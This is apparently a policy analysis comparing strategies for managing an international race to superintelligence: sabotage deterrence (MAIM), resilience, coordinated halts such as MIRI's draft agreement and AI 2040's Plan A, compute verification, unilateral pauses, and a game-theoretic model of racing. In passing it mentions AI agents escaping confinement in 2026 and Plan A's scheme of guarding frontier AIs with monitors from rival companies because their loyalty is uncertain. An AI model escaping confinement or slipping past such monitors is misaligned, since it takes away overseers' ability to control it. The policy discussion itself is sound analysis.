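Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM the month it appeared, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the commentary and other critics in September 2025. Mazarr repeated and extended the RAND argument in a later essay.

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because hitting hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland would take nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier development as far more fragile, because its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, companies guard their secrets badly, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

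The two sides may disagree because they are picturing different projects. A single huge training run in one place has few targets, but automated research could be spread over many sites, since copies of a model can work on separate experiments. A government trying to stop that research might need something like Mazarr's list. The threat may therefore be most credible before the recursive self-improvement it is supposed to prevent.

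Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on. This argument seems right, if incomplete. A government facing a 90% chance of losing a $100 billion project would still go ahead if it valued success at more than $1 trillion, and world dominance is presumably worth more than that to a government that wants it.

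A threat of sabotage changes the calculation only if it includes a punishment beyond the loss of the project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion but dislikes it, because threats to punish tend to be more dangerous than threats only to block a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods, and would make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored milder steps and refused to negotiate, everyone would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they only slow a race, which falls well short of the original claim that no power would dare to try.

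The RAND writers worry most about misjudgement. Each government would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid attention, without knowing when the critical moment had come. The writers call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, likewise contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise.

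Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague limits can deter. They cite American generals who have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also think their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, since states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if no one had named this dynamic.

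The second point is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but much weaker otherwise. A government that adopts MAIM has to keep attacks ready and leave its own projects exposed, even in years when nobody is racing. A vague line also works less well for AI than for power grids. A state can easily avoid wrecking another country's electricity supply, but its companies improve their AI models every few months and so cannot avoid moving towards the line.

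Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against MAIM. The Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM, by contrast, relies on going first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but consider it harmless, since MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack. But the difference matters in a crisis, because a president who must act before a rival's project finishes can't safely wait for better information, as one whose missiles would survive an attack could.

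These disputes rest on a disagreement about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields and years needed to turn discoveries into weapons or products. No single moment would therefore offer total dominance or justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that recursive AI improvement could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. Sabotage is mostly unnecessary if Mazarr is right, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, it may be necessary and still come too late.

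### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy starts from the same fear, that a race for an overwhelming and lasting advantage could lead to disaster, but it aims to make an attack on the United States pointless. If the AI industry were resilient enough, an attack could do little to interrupt progress. The country would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that rivals would be less tempted to use them.

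During the Cold War, missile submarines made the nuclear rivalry calmer because an enemy could not expect to destroy them all in a surprise attack. The hope is that a government confident of surviving a rival's AI breakthrough or sabotage will likewise feel less need to attack first.

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is a closely related strategy in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including dispersed and defended data centres, stronger cybersecurity and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

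Hardened data centres are reassuring in these plans, but under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's determined hardening as confirmation of belligerent intent. A government cannot fully pursue both strategies. The start of an American hardening programme would also give China a reason to act early if it believed that it could disrupt American projects this year but not in three years' time.

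Much of the spending on resilience is worthwhile whether or not China ever attacks, because hospitals and power companies need protection from criminals. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to identify the exact moment when AI becomes intolerable. But it provides no way to slow or stop dangerous AI development, and a promise never to interfere would apply even to a foreign project that was plainly losing control of its AI. Mazarr relies on alignment and control research to address that risk. Rideout therefore addresses the danger of war better than the danger of a badly built superintelligence.

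### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Barnett and Scher add Allied sabotage of Germany's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These attacks are the closest thing to evidence of how states respond to attempts to stop them from getting a decisive weapon. The table covers the best-known cases and leaves out assassinations and smaller incidents.

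| Target | Attack | Effect on the programme | Pushed into secrecy? | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1943–44 | Allied sabotage and bombing of heavy-water production in Norway | Lost its supply, though it was not close to a bomb | Already secret | Already under way |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike on the Osirak reactor | Lost the reactor, then turned to enriching uranium | Yes | No |
| Iraq, 1991 | Bombing during the Gulf War | Partial damage; inspectors dismantled the rest | No, inspectors came in | Already under way |
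| Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike on a reactor | Apparently ended | Already secret | No |
| Iran, about 2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Short delay | No, inspectors stayed | No |
| North Korea, about 2010 | Reported American cyber sabotage | No lasting effect | Already closed | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | Heavy damage | Yes, inspectors lost access | Yes, twelve days |
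| Iran, from February 2026 | American and Israeli air campaign | Heavy damage, but uranium may remain | Yes | Yes, for months |

Most of the attacks caused some delay, but only Syria's programme appears to have ended because of an attack alone. Three of the eight attacks made the targeted programme harder to observe. Two of the six attacks made outside an existing war escalated into wars, both with Iran. Eight cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the list probably misses sabotage that stayed secret because it worked.

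Cyber sabotage was the mildest method and had the smallest effect. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost and later installed many more.

The strikes since 2025 have done far more damage but haven't resolved the threat from Iran's nuclear program. The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum agreeing broadly and in principle to end the war, and the UN's nuclear inspectors planned to return, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In August experts still thought Iran might hold enough highly enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs, according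 to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

The most important result of the strikes on Iran for AI may be the loss of information. A year after the first strikes, IAEA inspectors had no information on Iran's uranium stockpile, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). MAIM depends on each side being able to see the other's projects. If an attack makes the victim shut everyone out, the attacker has to decide whether to attack again with less information than before.

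Model weights are easier to preserve than uranium, because a project can keep copies in several places. But chips are harder to replace than centrifuges were, at least for China, because Huawei makes much less compute than Nvidia. If the United States and China physically attacked each other's projects and destroyed equal numbers of chips, China would therefore take longer to recover. This gives the United States an advantage and China less reason to rely on threats of sabotage.

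None of the states that suffered air strikes had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which had tested one in 2006, reportedly faced only cyber sabotage. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, when it was close to its first bomb, but decided against it, and China tested the bomb in 1964. Soviet leaders also considered a strike in 1969 and held back. Both governments accepted a new nuclear power that frightened them because stopping it looked worse. No nuclear power has openly attacked another's weapons programme to keep it from getting ahead, though Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that superintelligence would frighten governments more than nuclear weapons did.

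### What this means for the four dangers

Threats of sabotage reduce the risk of losing control only if they delay AI development and somebody uses the extra time well. Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would set American development back by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney multiplies these to get about 25% and presents that as the chance of a six-month delay. But the second step already includes the delay, so on these numbers the chance of a delay is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

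Barnett and Scher point out that even if the threat worked, countries that no longer feared each other's dominance might still rush towards superintelligence for the money. The threat could also backfire. A piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that such a large first-mover advantage would lead a state to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to get in before its rival. Expecting sabotage would give a state another reason to hurry. A middling rating is reasonable if the final push towards superintelligence takes many months, but it is too high if the push takes weeks.

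The low rating for misuse depends more on nonproliferation than on sabotage. Threatening to sabotage the largest projects doesn't stop a company like Moonshot from publishing a model a few months behind them. The leading powers would have to agree to stop such releases, or threaten each other over them too. Otherwise, the risk of misuse would be close to what it is under light-touch regulation.

The high rating looks best supported for war. In Delaney's figures, the remaining 17% (0.42 − 0.25) is the chance that China's sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down. All three numbers are guesses, but that outcome deserves more attention than it gets, because it leaves two nuclear powers escalating with neither willing to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing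 from its rivals. Covert attacks add another risk because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances. The nuclear record offers some reassurance about covert cyber sabotage but very little about air strikes.

An effective threat of sabotage would reduce the risk of lock-in by preventing any one country from imposing its will on the rest, which is a substantial benefit. But it would only protect states that can sabotage each other. The United States and China could hold each other back and still stop India or Brazil from building any AI they disliked, with little fear of retaliation, so two governments would decide how far every other country's AI could advance.

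## Assessing a coordinated halt

A coordinated halt aims for the same delay as a threat of sabotage, but it works by agreement and relies on open inspections instead of spying. Barnett and Scher rate it low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lock-in, the best ratings they give any strategy. These ratings assume that governments have already set up the halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult.

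### Two designs

Barnett and Scher's institute, MIRI, would start with an off switch, meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work on demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft agreement under which governments would then use it. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to a full ban, since the political will for a ban does not exist yet.

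The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ceiling is well below the present frontier. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better one by using more compute. To stop progress by other routes, the agreement would also ban research towards more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

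*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal that slows AI development without ending it. The United States and China make the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. All training stops at first, then resumes in January 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, with AI at about the level of the best human experts.

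*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that the second stop is meant to give huge numbers of these AIs years to work out how to align something smarter than themselves. They would work in guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries, because nobody could yet be sure of their loyalty.

Enforcement in Plan A depends on building America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other country could quickly seize or destroy them.

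| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | A pause in all training, then a shared capability ceiling that rises in steps |
| Research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | All algorithms public, with joint decisions on which are too dangerous to use; frontier weights stay private |
| Monitoring | Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored site; interviews with researchers | Nearly all AI chips in licensed data centres, which the other side audits |
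| Enforcement | Export controls and sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt a project | Each side can destroy the other's compute |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | The United States and China, with other countries as observers who share the benefits |
| Exit | Years of success in solving alignment problems, scientific consensus and controls on misuse | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned, reached around 2040 in the scenario |

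The designs differ mainly over how long an agreement can last. Plan A notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, collapsed after about thirty years. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10) but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty (0.95^30). Plan A would therefore use the time to build AI that can help with alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* would support an indefinite halt if the deal were stable and more capable AI would add little to safety.

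Scher and colleagues consider it a gamble to rely on AI for alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, expects overall that people will not solve these problems in time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview.

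### Counting chips and checking what they do

Verification of a halt begins at the factories that make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Auditors at a few plants could record each new chip and track it to a licensed buyer.

Finding the chips already sold takes more work. Sales records give a first list, and each country would declare what it has. Neither would believe the other's declaration, so Scher and colleagues add customs data, electricity use, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspected sites. They argue that older chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because a hidden cluster can train the same model however many chips other people own.

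The third step is to find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors first have to tell whether a data centre is running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues propose giving them ongoing physical access at first, then replacing some visits with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judges that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, with serious effort. In one scheme, special-purpose hardware in each data centre could log samples of the work, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust could repeat them without revealing company secrets.

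The trusted site would have to repeat only a small part of the logged work. If 1% of the logged pieces were false, repeating 500 chosen at random would expose at least one false piece more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.99^500). The method fails if the operator can keep forbidden work out of the log, so inspectors also have to compare the log with the number of chips and the chips' power use.

These methods can show how much compute went into training a model, but not whether the model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature for governments to agree on a safety standard. A compute limit will therefore block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

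The last step is to monitor researchers as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would ban, few enough for governments to interview them and notice if many disappear into secret work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) still expects research on algorithms to be much harder to monitor than compute. A researcher can test an idea on a small machine and keep the result in a notebook.

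### What a covert project could achieve

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also concludes that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size could come from. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the world's research compute. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, a 200-fold cut makes it about 60 times slower (6^2.3). Without a deal, the scenario's AI takes two months to get from the level of top experts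 to superintelligence, so a covert project starting at the same level would take about ten years.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. The same calculation gives about three years at one end of Larsen's interval and about twenty at the other. The calculation also assumes that the two-month explosion uses all the world's research compute. If a single company with a fifth of that compute could match that speed, the gap would be 40-fold and the covert project would need only about three years. Larsen writes that the scenario's writers had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

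Half a million H100-equivalents, about six times the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, would also be hard to hide. A government could spread the chips across smaller sites, but each site would need power, staff and deliveries.

Stolen weights would help a covert project most, since they would let it skip years of training. This is one reason Plan A keeps frontier weights private while publishing the algorithms. In the scenario, both countries soon become confident that they can prevent such theft. Larsen says they could stay paused until they were confident, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

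### Why better algorithms weaken the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, which puts it at the edge of the banned category, would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years and would need no approval.

The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of normal progress in algorithms, the same chips could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today in about ten weeks.

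Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have no warning of another such jump. If progress continued for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those.

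Their ban on research follows from this arithmetic. Plan A would instead make research public, so that governments can see dangerous methods and forbid their use. Under the plan, developers would make AI more capable mainly by adding chips, because a covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a hundred million chips.

Both designs become harder to carry out over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later MIRI paper, lists the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

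### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make a failed deal more dangerous. Under the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the ceiling keeps developers from using it to race ahead. Davidson compares this hardware overhang to dry tinder stacked around a fire.

Davidson uses Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would be 25 times faster (5^2) if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5^4) if it broke down in 2040. One that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would have enough compute to start one, and each would be tempted to go first for fear that another would. They could also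 use a public library of banned algorithms.

Plan A would deter cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. Davidson doubts that the victim could detect cheating within hours or act before the cheater defended its data centres, and doubts even more that the victim would want to act.

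The deal depends on punishing cheaters, but fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking first, could also prevent that punishment. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China could expect to lose its own in return, and the United States might already have copied its improved models elsewhere. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from quickly rebuilding, so carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of both economies. China would come out weaker than the United States, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute in 2040 but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves that would survive.

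Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without waiting for a human. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone checked whether the alarm was real.

Davidson leans towards the alternative of halting construction of data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that looked safer, but few would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. However, new algorithms leak to covert projects, and developers may have to use models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Larsen agrees that a version of Plan A based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

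MIRI's agreement lets less potential for rapid AI progress build up because it also bans the research, but it leaves existing chips in place and allows factories to make more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore break out of the agreement quickly. Without the chips and factories, it might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They kept the chips because people want to keep using today's AI and a stricter agreement would be harder to win support for.

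How much this objection matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10%, and limited compute might have prevented an explosion, the extra compute could do great harm. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A despite this objection.

### Benefits, surveillance and the powers in charge

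Some people fear that a halt would permanently forfeit AI's benefits rather than delay them. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives much of AI's progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people would be unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as its supporters say. Investors could lose interest for a decade, but the knowledge, the chips and the hope of profit would remain. Permanent loss would be more likely if the institutions that imposed the halt came to depend on it.

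This objection is weaker against Plan A than against MIRI's agreement, because Plan A would give people AI as good as the best human experts by the mid-2030s. Alexander expects cancer cures by 2035 under the plan. Under MIRI's agreement, the public would keep today's general models and gain only new narrow ones, possibly for decades.

Surveillance is a more immediate worry for many people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover specialised chips costing about $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. That is a good answer for the first few years, but it weakens as algorithms improve and smaller machines become dangerous. It also doesn't address the monitoring of researchers. MIRI's agreement would let governments question scientists about their work and forbid some of it, and Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian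 government could abuse these powers. They think an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

The countries running a halt could also use it to entrench themselves. In both designs, the United States and China make the important decisions. They could approve their own projects as safe, refuse everyone else's, and keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries that international versions tend to concentrate power. Some of that concentration comes from the safety measures, because a body that approves new systems needs access to every developer's secrets. Plan A's open research reduces this danger, but other countries still have no real vote.

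Some Americans object for the opposite reason, that a halt would give up too much power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and level with it in algorithms. Davidson thinks that if the deal then failed, China's industrial strength could let it win the race, and that this would likely result in a single global dictator. But China would have little reason to sign an agreement that preserved the whole American lead.

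### Stopping alone

If governments do not agree to a halt, a company or country could stop by itself. Alexander argued against this strategy in an October 2026 post, calling it SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his argument before disputing it. According to that summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. The next best hope, in his view, is that the companies most worried about safety reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. He argues that if those companies stop and their best safety staff resign, less careful companies will be ahead when AI becomes dangerous.

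Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback amounts to racing, since every racer thinks it is the good one. Alexander answers that the first choice is a pause agreed by everyone and the second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause than the one Alexander attacks. A company would stop its frontier training, or all its research on making AI more capable, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and would resume training if they did not follow.

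Alexander's argument works against a permanent stop but much less well against Irving's version, because a company that can resume loses at most the length of the pause. That loss could still matter because Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, and either could lose first place by pausing for even a few weeks. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors' intentions, which companies seldom do.

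Anthropic provided a small test of slowing down on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to its next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

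The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The effect is presumably this small because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods and other companies keep training. The pause may matter more if a competitor follows Anthropic's example, but none had done so by 5 December.

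A government could slow every company in its country at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for secret capabilities research. Auditors would check the split. If a company had been using half its compute for research, this would be a tenfold cut, and Larsen estimates that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long.

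The obvious objection to an American pause is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might draw level after around six months. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, according to an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox. He expects Chinese progress to slow too, because it depends heavily on American progress. Nobody has measured how much it would slow, and Chinese companies would still have months to close the gap.

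Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, thinks there is a strong case for at least building the ability to slow down. If there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by slowing down, a government that has no way to do so has in effect accepted failure in those situations. Carlsmith distinguishes stopping, which needs only a rule and a way to check compliance, from approving the next step, which needs rivals to agree that a particular system is safe. An early halt could therefore begin before the question of safety was settled, as MIRI proposes, but it could not end well until it was.

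### Would governments agree?

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a coordinated halt, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said that AI should always remain under human control.

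The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The agreement would rule out Davidson's automatic bombing of data centres if both governments kept to it.

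None of this limits training runs, chips or research. The incident channel is still useful to a halt, because inspectors will sometimes find something odd and the two governments will need a way to ask about it. As Plan A stresses, China also has a reason to consider a deal, because it is behind and an enforced tie is better than losing. The United States would have to give up a lead that its president treats as an achievement.

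Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The narrower ban might win more votes and would address the step that both halt designs are mainly meant to prevent. It would still require a way to distinguish such work from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

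Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These measures fall far short of a ban, but they resemble the transparency measures at the start of MIRI's staged plan.

The public favors restraint more than policy does. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

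A person can hold both views and still oppose a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres, or one that would lose people their jobs and savings. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. On this evidence, a full halt looks unlikely in the next year or two. The early stages, such as tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment, look much more achievable, and a government could begin both before deciding whether to stop.

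### The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have tried to give up a decisive weapon before. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and its inspectors could enter any country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

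The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before inspections began. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Soviet leaders also expected Western countries to dominate the proposed international authority, and the talks failed.

Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, whereas they had never agreed to Baruch's plan. The convention banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

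The Baruch Plan had strong verification that the Soviet Union would not accept, and the Biological Weapons Convention was acceptable partly because it had none. A halt on AI needs to avoid both failures. It would be easier to verify than the convention because a frontier training run needs thousands of rare chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Plan A improves on the Baruch Plan's order of steps by having the United States and China stop at the same time and put their new data centres within each other's reach. However, the United States would still be ahead on the day it signed, and China might ask for compensation before admitting inspectors.

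The convention is also relevant to unilateral pauses. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the treaty followed within three years. This gives some support to Irving's hope that one party's restraint can bring others along, though the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then violated it. Nixon's decision was also fairly easy because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value, whereas officials in Washington and Beijing think AI has a lot.

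### The four dangers

The low rating for loss of control seems right as long as a halt holds. MIRI's agreement would keep anyone from training the systems people fear, while Plan A would build very capable AI and rely on guards, monitoring and confinement to contain it. After the agent escapes of 2026, nobody can assume developers are good at confinement, but Plan A gives them several years to improve under less time pressure. If either agreement collapsed, the risk could return higher than before, especially under Plan A, because the stock of chips would have grown for years.

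A halt would reduce misuse less than the low rating implies. No treaty can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and one signed in 2029, as in Plan A, would come after three more years of releases. A halt could still prevent more dangerous models from spreading, which matters most for biological weapons.

The low rating for war depends on members rarely needing force against countries that refuse to join. The United States and China together could put enough economic pressure on most countries to make force unnecessary, but they have no comparable way to coerce each other. If either suspected the other of running a covert project, it would be in the position of a government under MAIM, though with inspectors, better information and an official channel for asking questions before acting. These improvements on relying on spies justify a lower rating than the one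 for threats of sabotage. "Low" is generous for Plan A, because its arrangements for destroying data centres add a danger that MIRI's agreement does not have.

Lock-in deserves at least its medium rating. A halt prevents any one country or company from using superintelligence to dominate the rest, but it gives two governments lasting authority over a technology that everyone else wants. MIRI's agreement extends that authority to research and could make it last decades longer. Plan A ends sooner, but in its final stage governments hand control of their nuclear weapons to AIs they believe are aligned. If that belief were wrong, nobody could take back control.

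## Modelling the race between states

Arguments for racing and for restraint both depend on a guess about how a rival will behave. A formal model can show how much danger a government would have to perceive before racing stopped being worthwhile, and which of its other beliefs affect that decision, but it cannot supply the guess about the rival.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A state that wins safely gains V, and its rival loses L. If both hold back, each gains B, the value of slower and safer AI. Racing may cause a catastrophe in which both states lose C. The probability of catastrophe is r1 if one state races and r2 if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The table gives one state's average payoff.

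| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | B | −(1 − r1)L − r1C |
| **State races** | (1 − r1)V − r1C | (1 − r2)(V − L)/2 − r2C |

A state facing a restrained rival gains from racing only if (1 − r1)V − r1C is greater than B. Collecting the terms in r1 gives V − B > r1(V + C), so racing pays only while

r1 < (V − B)/(V + C).

If V = 10, L = 10, B = 4 and C = 50, the threshold is 6/60, or 10%. These values, like all the numbers in this game, are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The next table compares a risk below the threshold with one above it.

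| Illustrative payoff to a state that | r1 = 5%, r2 = 10% | r1 = 20%, r2 = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| restrains, as its rival does | 4 | 4 |
| races alone | 7 | −2 |
| restrains while its rival races | −12 | −18 |
| races, as its rival does | −5 | −15 |

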